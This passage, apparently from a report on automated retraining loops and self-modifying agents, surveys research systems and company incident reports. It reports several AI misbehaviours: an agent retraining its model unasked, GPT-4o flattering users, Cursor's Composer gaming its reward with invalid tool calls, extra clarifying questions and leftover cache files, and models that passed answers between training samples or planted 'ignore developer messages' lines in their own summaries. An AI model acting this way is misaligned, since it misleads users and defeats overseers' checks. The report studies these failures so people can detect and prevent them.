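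It is therefore safest to protect the file that the service loads. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in a security vendor's list of risks, recommends write-protecting an agent's code and settings, keeping versions, verifying that files are intact, and requiring approval for changes. For weights, the service could compute a short fingerprint of the file at start-up and run only if it matched an approved one. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, however the agent made it. This only works if the agent can't edit the list of approved fingerprints.

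Some systems rely on instructions instead. The task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) instructs an agent rewriting itself not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. Such an instruction is worth including, since Irregular's agent had received no instructions about the model. But it works only if the agent complies, whereas a file permission still applies when the agent misreads the prompt.

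### Systems built to change themselves

Irregular's agent changed its model as a side effect of a repair. Other researchers build agents to improve themselves, and can decide in advance which parts may change. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes three such parts: assets such as memory and tools, the architecture that organises the work, and the model's parameters. Two of the best-documented systems do not change the parameters.

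In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own Python code, including its tools and workflow, while its underlying language model stays fixed. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each rewrite on programming tasks instead.

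The system ran for 80 rounds, each starting with an agent picked from an archive, with preference for high scorers with few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code to make a new agent. The new agent was tested on ten tasks, then on more if it did well. It joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

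A bad change is easy to undo because working agents stay in the archive and the system can always branch from an older one. The archive also improved the results, as a variant that always built on the newest version did worse. This gives operators who update incrementally a reason to keep old versions even when nothing has gone wrong. The agents could not change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which agents to branch from, and the researchers ran the experiments in a sandbox with human oversight.

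The tests covered only coding skill, so a new agent could pass them all even if a rewrite had removed the step of asking for confirmation before deleting files. Zhang and colleagues also imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but leave this to future work because of the computing power and complexity involved.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-rewriting to OpenClaw, an agent system that people use through services such as Slack and Discord. MOSS changes the harness, the ordinary code around the model, which routes messages, manages sessions and runs tools. To find faults to fix, it regularly scans recent conversations for ones that went badly, and users can flag others. After a command starts the process, an external coding agent diagnoses the fault, plans a fix and writes it. The same kind of coding agent reviews the plan and the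 code separately.

MOSS then runs the candidate several times on each request that had failed, in isolated containers. If the candidate fixes the failures, MOSS notifies the user and waits for permission to install it. The user can first read the plan, the code changes and the scores. After installing the new version, MOSS checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds, and restores the last version known to work unless the new one passes three checks in a row.

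These last checks establish only that the software is running. A version that gave quick but false answers would pass, and someone would have to notice the problem later. The rollback replaces the code but leaves conversations, memory and credentials unchanged. Users therefore keep their data, but any bad notes the faulty version saved to memory will still be there for the restored version.

Cai and colleagues tested the whole process on four audit tasks, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the fixed model. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61, still below the pass mark of 0.75. They took the failures to correct from the same four tasks they used to measure the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent got worse at anything else. They also had the system give the user's consent automatically, so the test doesn't measure how well people would judge a proposed change.

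Both systems select changes by the same kind of performance they are trying to improve, and neither separately tests honesty or refusals. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, names independent validation as one of the central constraints on such systems. Independent validation is easier when the model stays fixed. A programmer could read the 177 lines that the MOSS fix added across three files before approving it, but nobody can review a fine-tuned model that way.

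*SIA-W* describes a system that first improves the code around its model and then trains the model on feedback from the task. On LawBench, a legal test, the system scored 16 percentage points higher when it did both than when it changed only the code. Gains like this give developers a reason to allow retraining despite its disadvantages.

### Whether this has happened outside experiments

Irregular built the environment in which its agent retrained the shared model, and gave the agent every tool it needed. The result shows that an ordinary request can lead to such an update, but not how often this happens in companies. No case from ordinary use has become widely known. The nearest example was deliberate and left the model's weights unchanged. According to Mentat's *The model that tuned itself*, the Chinese developer MiniMax had an internal version of its M2.7 model rewrite its own harness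 for more than 100 rounds without a person in the loop, keeping or reverting each change.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, so more agents may soon have the access that Irregular's had. An unrequested update that worked would also look like a successful repair. The complaints would stop, and the company might not notice that it was running a different model unless it compared the deployed weights with the last approved version.

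## Companies' reports on updates that went wrong

Companies' incident reports describe services with real users, whereas Irregular used a test system it had built itself. The best reports give dates, test results and reasons for decisions that outsiders couldn't otherwise learn. None of the well-documented cases is a pure example of a self-triggered loop that damaged a model's values. In the most serious case, people approved the update, and another case involved no training. These cases are still the best public evidence of how long companies take to notice a bad update and undo it.

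### How user ratings entered GPT-4o's training

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model. People chose the reward signals and their weights, but the training ran automatically. The model wrote responses, the reward signals scored them, and the software made high-scoring responses more likely.

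The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The signal was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings of deployed models helped train the next version, which made the update part of a retraining loop. People decided to make and release the update, so the loop was not self-triggered.

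The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the main training signal scores a frank reply 7 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings score the frank reply 6 and the flattering one 9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.3. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.7. Three changes that each shifted a tenth of the total weight to user ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the system to flatter users.

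Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour by training models with simulated users. The GPT-4o update is stronger evidence that real users' ratings can contribute to it, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

### Why the reviewers approved it

OpenAI ran automated tests of the candidate's maths, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy.

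Experienced staff then talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch rather than hold back the update on the testers' impression alone.

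*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and praising the user.

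The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

People reviewed this update and approved it despite a correct warning, so requiring a person's signature on every update wouldn't have prevented the failure. The reviewers had to weigh an impression against favourable numbers, but those numbers were less independent than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures in the A/B test. If the training worked at all, the ratings were likely to rise whether or not the replies had become more useful. Choosing the candidate that brought the most people back each day added the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, because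 it favoured a model for its effect on users' later behaviour.

A dedicated test was feasible. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

### A rollback to a model with the same fault

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users noticed problems almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not working as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

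The public complaints reached OpenAI within days, although the A/B test had found nothing wrong. One likely reason is that an A/B test averages users' reactions. If most people mildly enjoy the flattery and a few find it alarming, the average goes up. In public, the alarmed users do most of the complaining. An operator could look for signs of the same problem before launch by reading the test group's most negative comments as well as checking its average rating.

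The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, which it was compared with HH. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback took a day, but ChatGPT did not get a less flattering default model until GPT-5 in August, more than three months later.

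Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases extend well beyond the few days when HH was in service, and case reports can't establish how many of the crises the model caused. They show why it matters which version a company rolls back to. If a fault has built up over several updates, rolling back to the previous version leaves most of it in place. The operator then needs an older version with recorded results on the behaviour in question, and must be willing to lose some newer skills.

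OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only an expert's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce every update with its known limitations. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded afterwards that no launch is small. A company whose retraining loop releases several versions a day would find it hard to act on that conclusion.

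In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Longer-term measures should penalise flattery that people come to resent, but they could also reward a model for making people dependent on it, since a dependent user may stay satisfied for months.

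OpenAI has since found a safer use for users' reactions. It describes on its alignment blog how it uses AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to check whether the model had misbehaved. The company doesn't use mood as a training target, so training doesn't directly reward the model for manipulating the measure. The method will still tend to miss conversations in which the user enjoys being misled.

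The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### A verbal habit that spread between models

Some faults spread too gradually for anyone to object to a particular release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The main cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that users could select. The reward happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures.

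The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without them. OpenAI thinks recycled text helped spread the habit. Some of a model's replies in training become examples for later training, and many of GPT-5.5's examples contained the words. This was a feedback loop between models, although the recycled text came from training sessions, not from conversations with users, and people launched each model.

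The first sign was in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the colleagues checking these complaints to look for them too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, but this did not seem alarming at the time. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, analysts found that Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others.

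This clue led engineers to compare training outputs with and without the words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to favour outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and ended up with the same habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

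The correction therefore took more than four months from the first measurement and came too late for the next model. Engineers could count goblins by searching for the word and delete the examples that contained it, but word searches won't find more serious faults such as false confidence or a slightly greater readiness to agree. The investigation gave OpenAI new tools for auditing model behaviour, which will matter more than the goblin fix if they also work on habits without a distinctive vocabulary.

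### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer is the closest published case to a self-triggered loop in a language model. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described software that records how programmers respond to the current version, turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. The new version then goes through automated tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and Cursor deploys it if it shows no significant regression. At one version every five hours, this could produce 33 versions a week. Jackson and colleagues don't mention human approval of individual versions, but they don't rule it out.

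The cycle is short because rewards are most informative when they concern the version that the software is about to adjust. Feedback on older versions makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A day of human review would slow the loop, but the feedback could still concern the current version if training waited for the review to finish.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and the delay before a response by 10.3%. All three changes benefit programmers, but the first two metrics measure what programmers notice, so working code with a missing security check could count as a success in both.

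Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. One involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. This probably happened because training kept discouraging ordinary failures but not invalid calls, so invalid calls became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples.

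In the other hack, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues give no dates for either problem, so it isn't clear how many versions were affected or how long users were affected.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues expect real users to expose cheating that a simulator would reward. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

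The argument depends on that condition, and both hacks arose because it was false. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example before the annoyance could affect training. Programmers who were asked too many questions also had no reliable way to lower the score. Engineers noticed the questions by watching a chart. Real users provide evidence that a simulator can't, but someone has to collect and examine it.

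Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from spring 2026, includes arguments for and against training on real use. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. Training on real use avoids that problem. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, pointed out that a bad attempt in the live product affects a customer, rather than just wasting some computing time as it would in simulation. The guests kept the reward signal secret, so outsiders can't check whether it reflects what users want.

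Cassano also said that Cursor was still updating the model every few hours and trying to shorten the interval, but would eventually have to lengthen it as Composer took on longer tasks. Longer intervals would leave more time for review, but each piece of feedback would then cover hours of work, making it harder to tell which step caused a problem.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports new reward hacks, this time in training on artificial tasks. When Cursor removed a function from a program and asked the model to rebuild it, the model recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. AI monitoring tools helped engineers find both hacks. The announcement doesn't mention the five-hour loop, so it's unclear whether Composer 2.5 learned from live use in the same way.

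### A bad input file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, suffered its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. The cause was a data refresh, not retraining. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses to make this estimate. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and software sent it to the entire network without human approval. Cloudflare updated the file this fast because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

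Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the model's feature file. The file went over a limit of 200 features, although the model normally used about 60. This crashed the company's newer traffic software, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. A retraining loop is more likely to fail this way than to stop running, because a badly trained model usually keeps producing answers.

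| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic began to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detected the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers routed two affected services around the fault |
| 13:37 | The team was confident that the file was the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stopped new files and finished testing an old one |
| 14:30 | A correct file was in place worldwide, and most services recovered |
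| 17:06 | All services were back to normal |

The automated test detected the failure after three minutes, and engineers took another two hours to find the cause. At first they suspected an attack. The permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down too, by coincidence. A log that matched each file's size and release time to the failures might have helped engineers find the cause sooner.

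Engineers stopped the automatic rebuilds as well as restoring an old file. If they had only restored the file, the next bad one could have replaced it within five minutes. An operator who rolls back a model likewise has to pause the retraining trigger.

Cloudflare promised to check files it generates itself as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches for turning off features across the network. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

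### Mail filters and what a rollback leaves behind

Mail filters, this report's running example, fail less dramatically. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft's Exchange Online flagged legitimate Adobe emails as spam for 50 hours in April 2025. Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model that misclassified them because they were too similar to spam. If a bad update causes an error like this, rolling back the update can fix it. But the error can also appear in an unchanged model when spammers start to imitate Adobe, and then there is no update to roll back.

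A later incident shows that correcting the filter may not be enough. In February 2026, Exchange Online's anti-phishing system blocked legitimate business emails for about a week. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that Microsoft was still working through the trapped messages on 10 February, when it found a fault in the unblocking process. Restoring an old model changes only future decisions, so the operator still has to find and reverse those the faulty model made. That requires a record of which version made each decision.

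### What is known about Tay

Writers on data poisoning often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious use.

It is much less clear that Tay was a retraining loop. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* repeats the common account that the bot used people's responses to refine its conversational model. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't specify how Tay learned. Some of the offensive posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay may also have stored phrases from earlier conversations while its weights stayed the same. The case is good evidence that strangers will try to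 corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but not of how quickly they could poison a model through retraining.

### Which failures companies publish

Companies sometimes report a failure because the public has already seen it. Cloudflare's error pages appeared on its customers' websites, and GPT-4o's users complained in public. Other reports did the company little harm. The goblins were funny, and Cursor described Composer's reward hacks in an article promoting its training method, after fixing both problems. A company has much less reason to report a slow decline in honesty that only its own engineers have noticed. Readers can therefore learn from published cases that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, especially as companies rarely say how many updates they made without trouble.

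OpenAI's report on the GPT-4o update was detailed and unusually frank about the company's mistakes, but it left out the important fact that the restored version was also sycophantic. Readers learned this later from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Companies also choose when to report an incident. In 2026 OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that the company's leaders had known for weeks without saying so.

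OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, together with six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. The company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay any disclosure. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

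In one of the six incidents, models used an internal software repository as a message board to swap requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate. If borrowed answers raise a model's score, training will reinforce the borrowing. In another incident, an unreleased model included instructions to ignore developer messages in summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A model reads these summaries when it continues a task, so the instructions can change its behaviour without any change to its weights.

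OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the incidents as behaviour observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both accounts are right, at least one incident went unnoticed for more than four months.

The framework should reveal more failures, but OpenAI still decides which cases qualify and how fast each one proceeds. The framework also covers only incidents, not the ordinary use of customers' data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index from the Stanford research centre CRFM, gives the company zero for disclosing which of its products supply the usage data that train its models. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which of OpenAI's updates belong to a retraining loop.

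## Outage records and interviews covering many pipelines

A company can choose which individual failures to write about, but it has less room to choose when it counts one pipeline's outages over many years, or all the models that thousands of pipelines trained. Google engineers have published a study of each kind. Both are now dated and mostly cover models that predict and rank things rather than chatbots. The main newer counts cover services that run models, not the loops that retrain them.

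### What broke one Google pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous training pipelines. They classified the outages by whether machine learning was the cause and by whether they happened because the pipeline was a distributed system, meaning software spread over many computers that have to coordinate. According to Huyen's (2022) notes for a Stanford course, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning. These were typically scheduling errors or errors in joining data from several sources.

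That leaves 36 outages, or 37.5%, for machine learning. In *Demystifying Machine Learning in Production*, Google reliability engineer McGlohon (2021) later put the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40%. A stricter definition may explain the lower ML figure. The 30% and 40% shouldn't be added, because the original study made the two classifications separately and one outage could fall under both. Huyen also points out that the two categories are hard to separate, since an ordinary server crash may happen only because training needed so much computing power.

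McGlohon names badly validated rollouts, overload and unexpected interactions between systems as the usual causes. Google's other services have had similar trouble. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of reviews of outages between 2010 and 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%, so more than two thirds followed the release of a change.

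Ordinary release practices, such as testing a change in a staging environment first and making it easy to undo, can prevent many of these. A new batch of data can change the service as much as new code can, so McGlohon recommends checking data and saved models too.

Bugs can also start a retraining run. The chief technology officer of a monitoring company told Huyen he estimated that human errors caused 80% of the drift his service detected. Her examples of such errors include filling in missing values incorrectly and using the wrong model version. This is one executive's guess, but it suggests that many drift alarms come from faults that retraining can't fix.

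### What outage records leave out

Somebody has to notice a failure before it can enter an outage record. A crashed server returns an error page, but a user who can't read the language can't tell a bad translation from a good one. Huyen notes that people use Google Translate's incorrect translations for this reason. Underwood (2021) told a conference of reliability engineers that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to detect an incident.

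The Google count covers only failures that engineers recorded as outages, so it doesn't establish that machine learning causes only a third of the harm. A chatbot could become slightly more flattering with every update and never have an outage. Huyen expects the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as the surrounding software matures.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) provides a newer count, from Microsoft. About half of the incidents (49.8%) showed up as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and 14.5% as invalid inference. The comparison with Microsoft's other cloud services is more useful here:

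| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People detected well over a third of the generative AI incidents, rather than automated monitors. A rule that rolls back a model when an alarm goes off would not have helped with those until a person stepped in. Part of the delay in fixing them came from reports reaching the wrong team first.

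A second recent count can hide bad updates in a broader category. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts incidents into four groups by root cause, and puts invalid weights in the same group as misconfigured headers. If an incident had several causes, the researchers chose the one mentioned earliest in its summary. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it records only one cause, and a retraining failure usually results from a chain of them.

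*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers incidents of the kind outage logs are most likely to miss. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, a system running language-model agents had 22 incidents in which every automated indicator stayed green while the system was failing, about one every two and a half days. The study includes only such incidents, so it can't show what share of all failures they make up, and this one system may not be typical.

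Its review method would suit a retraining loop. Before fixing anything, engineers must identify a trigger, an amplifier that spread the fault, and a "concealer", the missing check that let the fault go undetected until a person noticed. Suppose a mail filter starts losing messages in a minority language. The trigger might be a mislabelled batch, the amplifier a rule that trains on new batches automatically, and the concealer the lack of a test in that language. Removing only the batch would leave the automatic training rule in place and the language untested.

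### How many retrained models reach users

Outage records also leave out updates that caused no trouble. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a full count. It analyses records of 3,000 pipelines at Google, which trained more than 450,000 models in about four months for products such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. It excludes pipelines that never deployed a model.

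The pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average. Most trained about one model a day, but 1.12% made more than 100 updates a day, and a few trained close to a thousand models. Some runs started on a schedule or when data arrived, and others started because a developer changed something and reran the pipeline, so not all of the runs were self-triggered.

Most of the models never reached users. The share deployed is given as one in four in the paper's introduction, but works out to about 20% in its detailed analysis. The difference may come from how the figures were averaged. A typical pipeline trained about three undeployed models between deployments, which gives one in four, whereas the 20% counts all models together and so gives more weight to pipelines that trained more models.

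A model might stay behind because it failed a check, because it was no better than the current one, or because the deployment system was limiting the number of releases. Xin and colleagues tested four general explanations and found none sufficient:

- Release limits looked unlikely, because a run took 168 hours on average while deployments were about 40 hours apart. This argument is weaker than it seems, since a pipeline can have several runs going at once.
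- Some types of model were deployed more often than others, but no type reached 60%.
- The data had changed about as much before a deployed model as before an undeployed one.
- The training code was the same as in the previous run for 84% of deployed models and 85% of undeployed ones.

However, before training began, a classifier that combined many such clues could predict the outcomes with a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using it to cancel unpromising runs could have avoided half of the wasted computation without blocking any model that was later deployed.

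Xin and colleagues treat undeployed models mainly as waste, but some may be evidence that checks are working. Only about half of the pipelines, though, contained the standard steps that block a model when its data have errors or its scores are too low. Some of the others may have had their own checks, and the records don't show how many bad models the pipelines deployed.

A rejected model can still influence later ones. Some pipelines start training from the weights of an earlier model, even one that was never deployed, and these pipelines accounted for 9% of the runs. If the check blocks a candidate because it has become dishonest, and the next run starts from that candidate, the new model can have the same fault and still narrowly pass. The operator should restart from the last approved version instead.

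These volumes also limit what human review can do. If 20% of 450,000 models went into service over 130 days, Google was deploying around 700 a day from these pipelines. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 350 hours a day. A company is unlikely to pay for that to check advertising models, but it could afford to have people review a chatbot that deploys one or two versions a day.

### Engineers' accounts of retraining and rollback

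Pipeline records show only how often engineers do something, but interviews can explain why. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022, and *Operationalizing Machine Learning* gives the fullest account of those interviews. Each engineer worked for a different organisation (six small, six medium and six large), and the researchers recruited them through professional networks and open calls. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* reports that the main themes had settled by the 16th interview. That suggests more interviews with similar people would have added little, but interviews with 18 volunteers can't establish how common a practice is.

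The engineers retrained on schedules that suited their operations. One, at a cybersecurity company, said their team retrained daily partly for simplicity and partly so that poor performance would never last longer than a day. Several weren't worried about gradual drift because frequent retraining corrected for it, though retraining doesn't correct wrong labels.

Six engineers described switching to a simpler, older or freshly retrained model when one failed. One team kept a standby model and used it whenever the main model's performance dropped, as long as the standby was still performing within a set range. Another temporarily accepted a less profitable model to keep something running. Old versions were useful to these teams mainly because finding the cause of a fault could take a long time.

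Finding the cause was harder still when nobody had written down how the pipeline worked. Seven engineers complained of undocumented knowledge. In one company, nobody touched parts of a pipeline running in production because the developer who understood them had left. Another engineer had inherited models so old and poorly documented that it was unclear how they should behave. An operator who doesn't know a model's normal behaviour can't recognise when it silently drifts. Automation makes this situation more likely, because a pipeline can keep retraining for years after the last person who understood it has left.

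Better tools have solved only part of the problem. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) finds that software often records the history of data and models by default, but stores it separately from the monitoring signals. An engineer who receives an alarm still has to work out which change it relates to.

One engineer said that about 90% of alarms needed no immediate action and that "you typically ignore most alerts". When dozens of data columns each have an alarm, at least one is likely to go off even if the model is fine. New staff dreaded their first week on call, and one company had built another model to learn which alarms people acted on. Some teams silenced alarms, which risked hiding a real decline in the model's performance.

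The interviews give mixed evidence about human review. A manager working on self-driving vehicles recalled a large code change that had flipped the correct labels. Someone caught the error by reading the code. It would have lowered accuracy only slightly in production, and the manager could think of no other way anyone would have found it. Yet several engineers, including this manager, felt that code review wasn't very useful and did it because it was considered good practice.

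Reviewers' criteria also matter. At one company, the product team approved a model for full deployment if significantly more people subscribed. This criterion has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test, since a chatbot that misled people into subscribing would pass.

### Teams that build on language models

Those interviews predate ChatGPT, and the engineers mostly ran predictive models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied teams that build agents on language models. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot.

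Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without changing the weights. Five fine-tuned on examples, three of them only for some clients, and one used a model trained by trial and error. At most six teams, then, could have been running a retraining loop on their own weights, and the number may be lower because fine-tuning a model once isn't a loop. Teams avoided tuning partly because they would have to redo it, at some cost, whenever the underlying model changed.

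For most of these teams, the model's provider decides on the update that matters. Teams fit their prompts and tests to one model's behavior, and a newer model can break them, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. This is a form of rollback, but it works only while the provider still offers the old model.

Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people judge outputs, and 52% used another language model as a judge. Interviewed teams that used AI judges always combined them with human review, typically by sending experts the cases where the judge was unsure and a random sample of the rest. An operator could check a retrained chatbot the same way. But 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test questions with expected answers, which makes it hard to compare a new version with the previous one.

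Pan and colleagues warn that their sample over-represents their own contacts and companies willing to take part, and that the figures aren't fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures are also a year old, and three more teams were already planning to train models by trial and error.

Teams that retrain language models rarely publish how reliably the process works. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, read the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Only three reported results from more than one training run, and none gave the chance that a new run would miss a required score. Suppose the required score is 80, and nine runs reach 85 while the tenth gets 60. The average is 82.5, so the training recipe looks safe, but one update in ten will fall short. Across 2,124 training runs, they found that judging recipes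 by their average score often meant approving ones whose failure rate exceeded the stated limit. They propose that developers publish the failure rate, along with who set the acceptable risk and who accepted it.

### Why incident databases can't give a failure rate

Public databases collect reports of AI harm from many companies, but they can't show how often retraining goes wrong because they don't capture every incident. American law requires airlines to report accidents, but no such duty covered AI systems when the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, began. It therefore gathered cases notorious enough for the press or researchers to cover, and it describes its contents as "public incidents" rather than all incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts five such databases and notes that they depend mainly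 on reports from citizens and data entry by volunteers.

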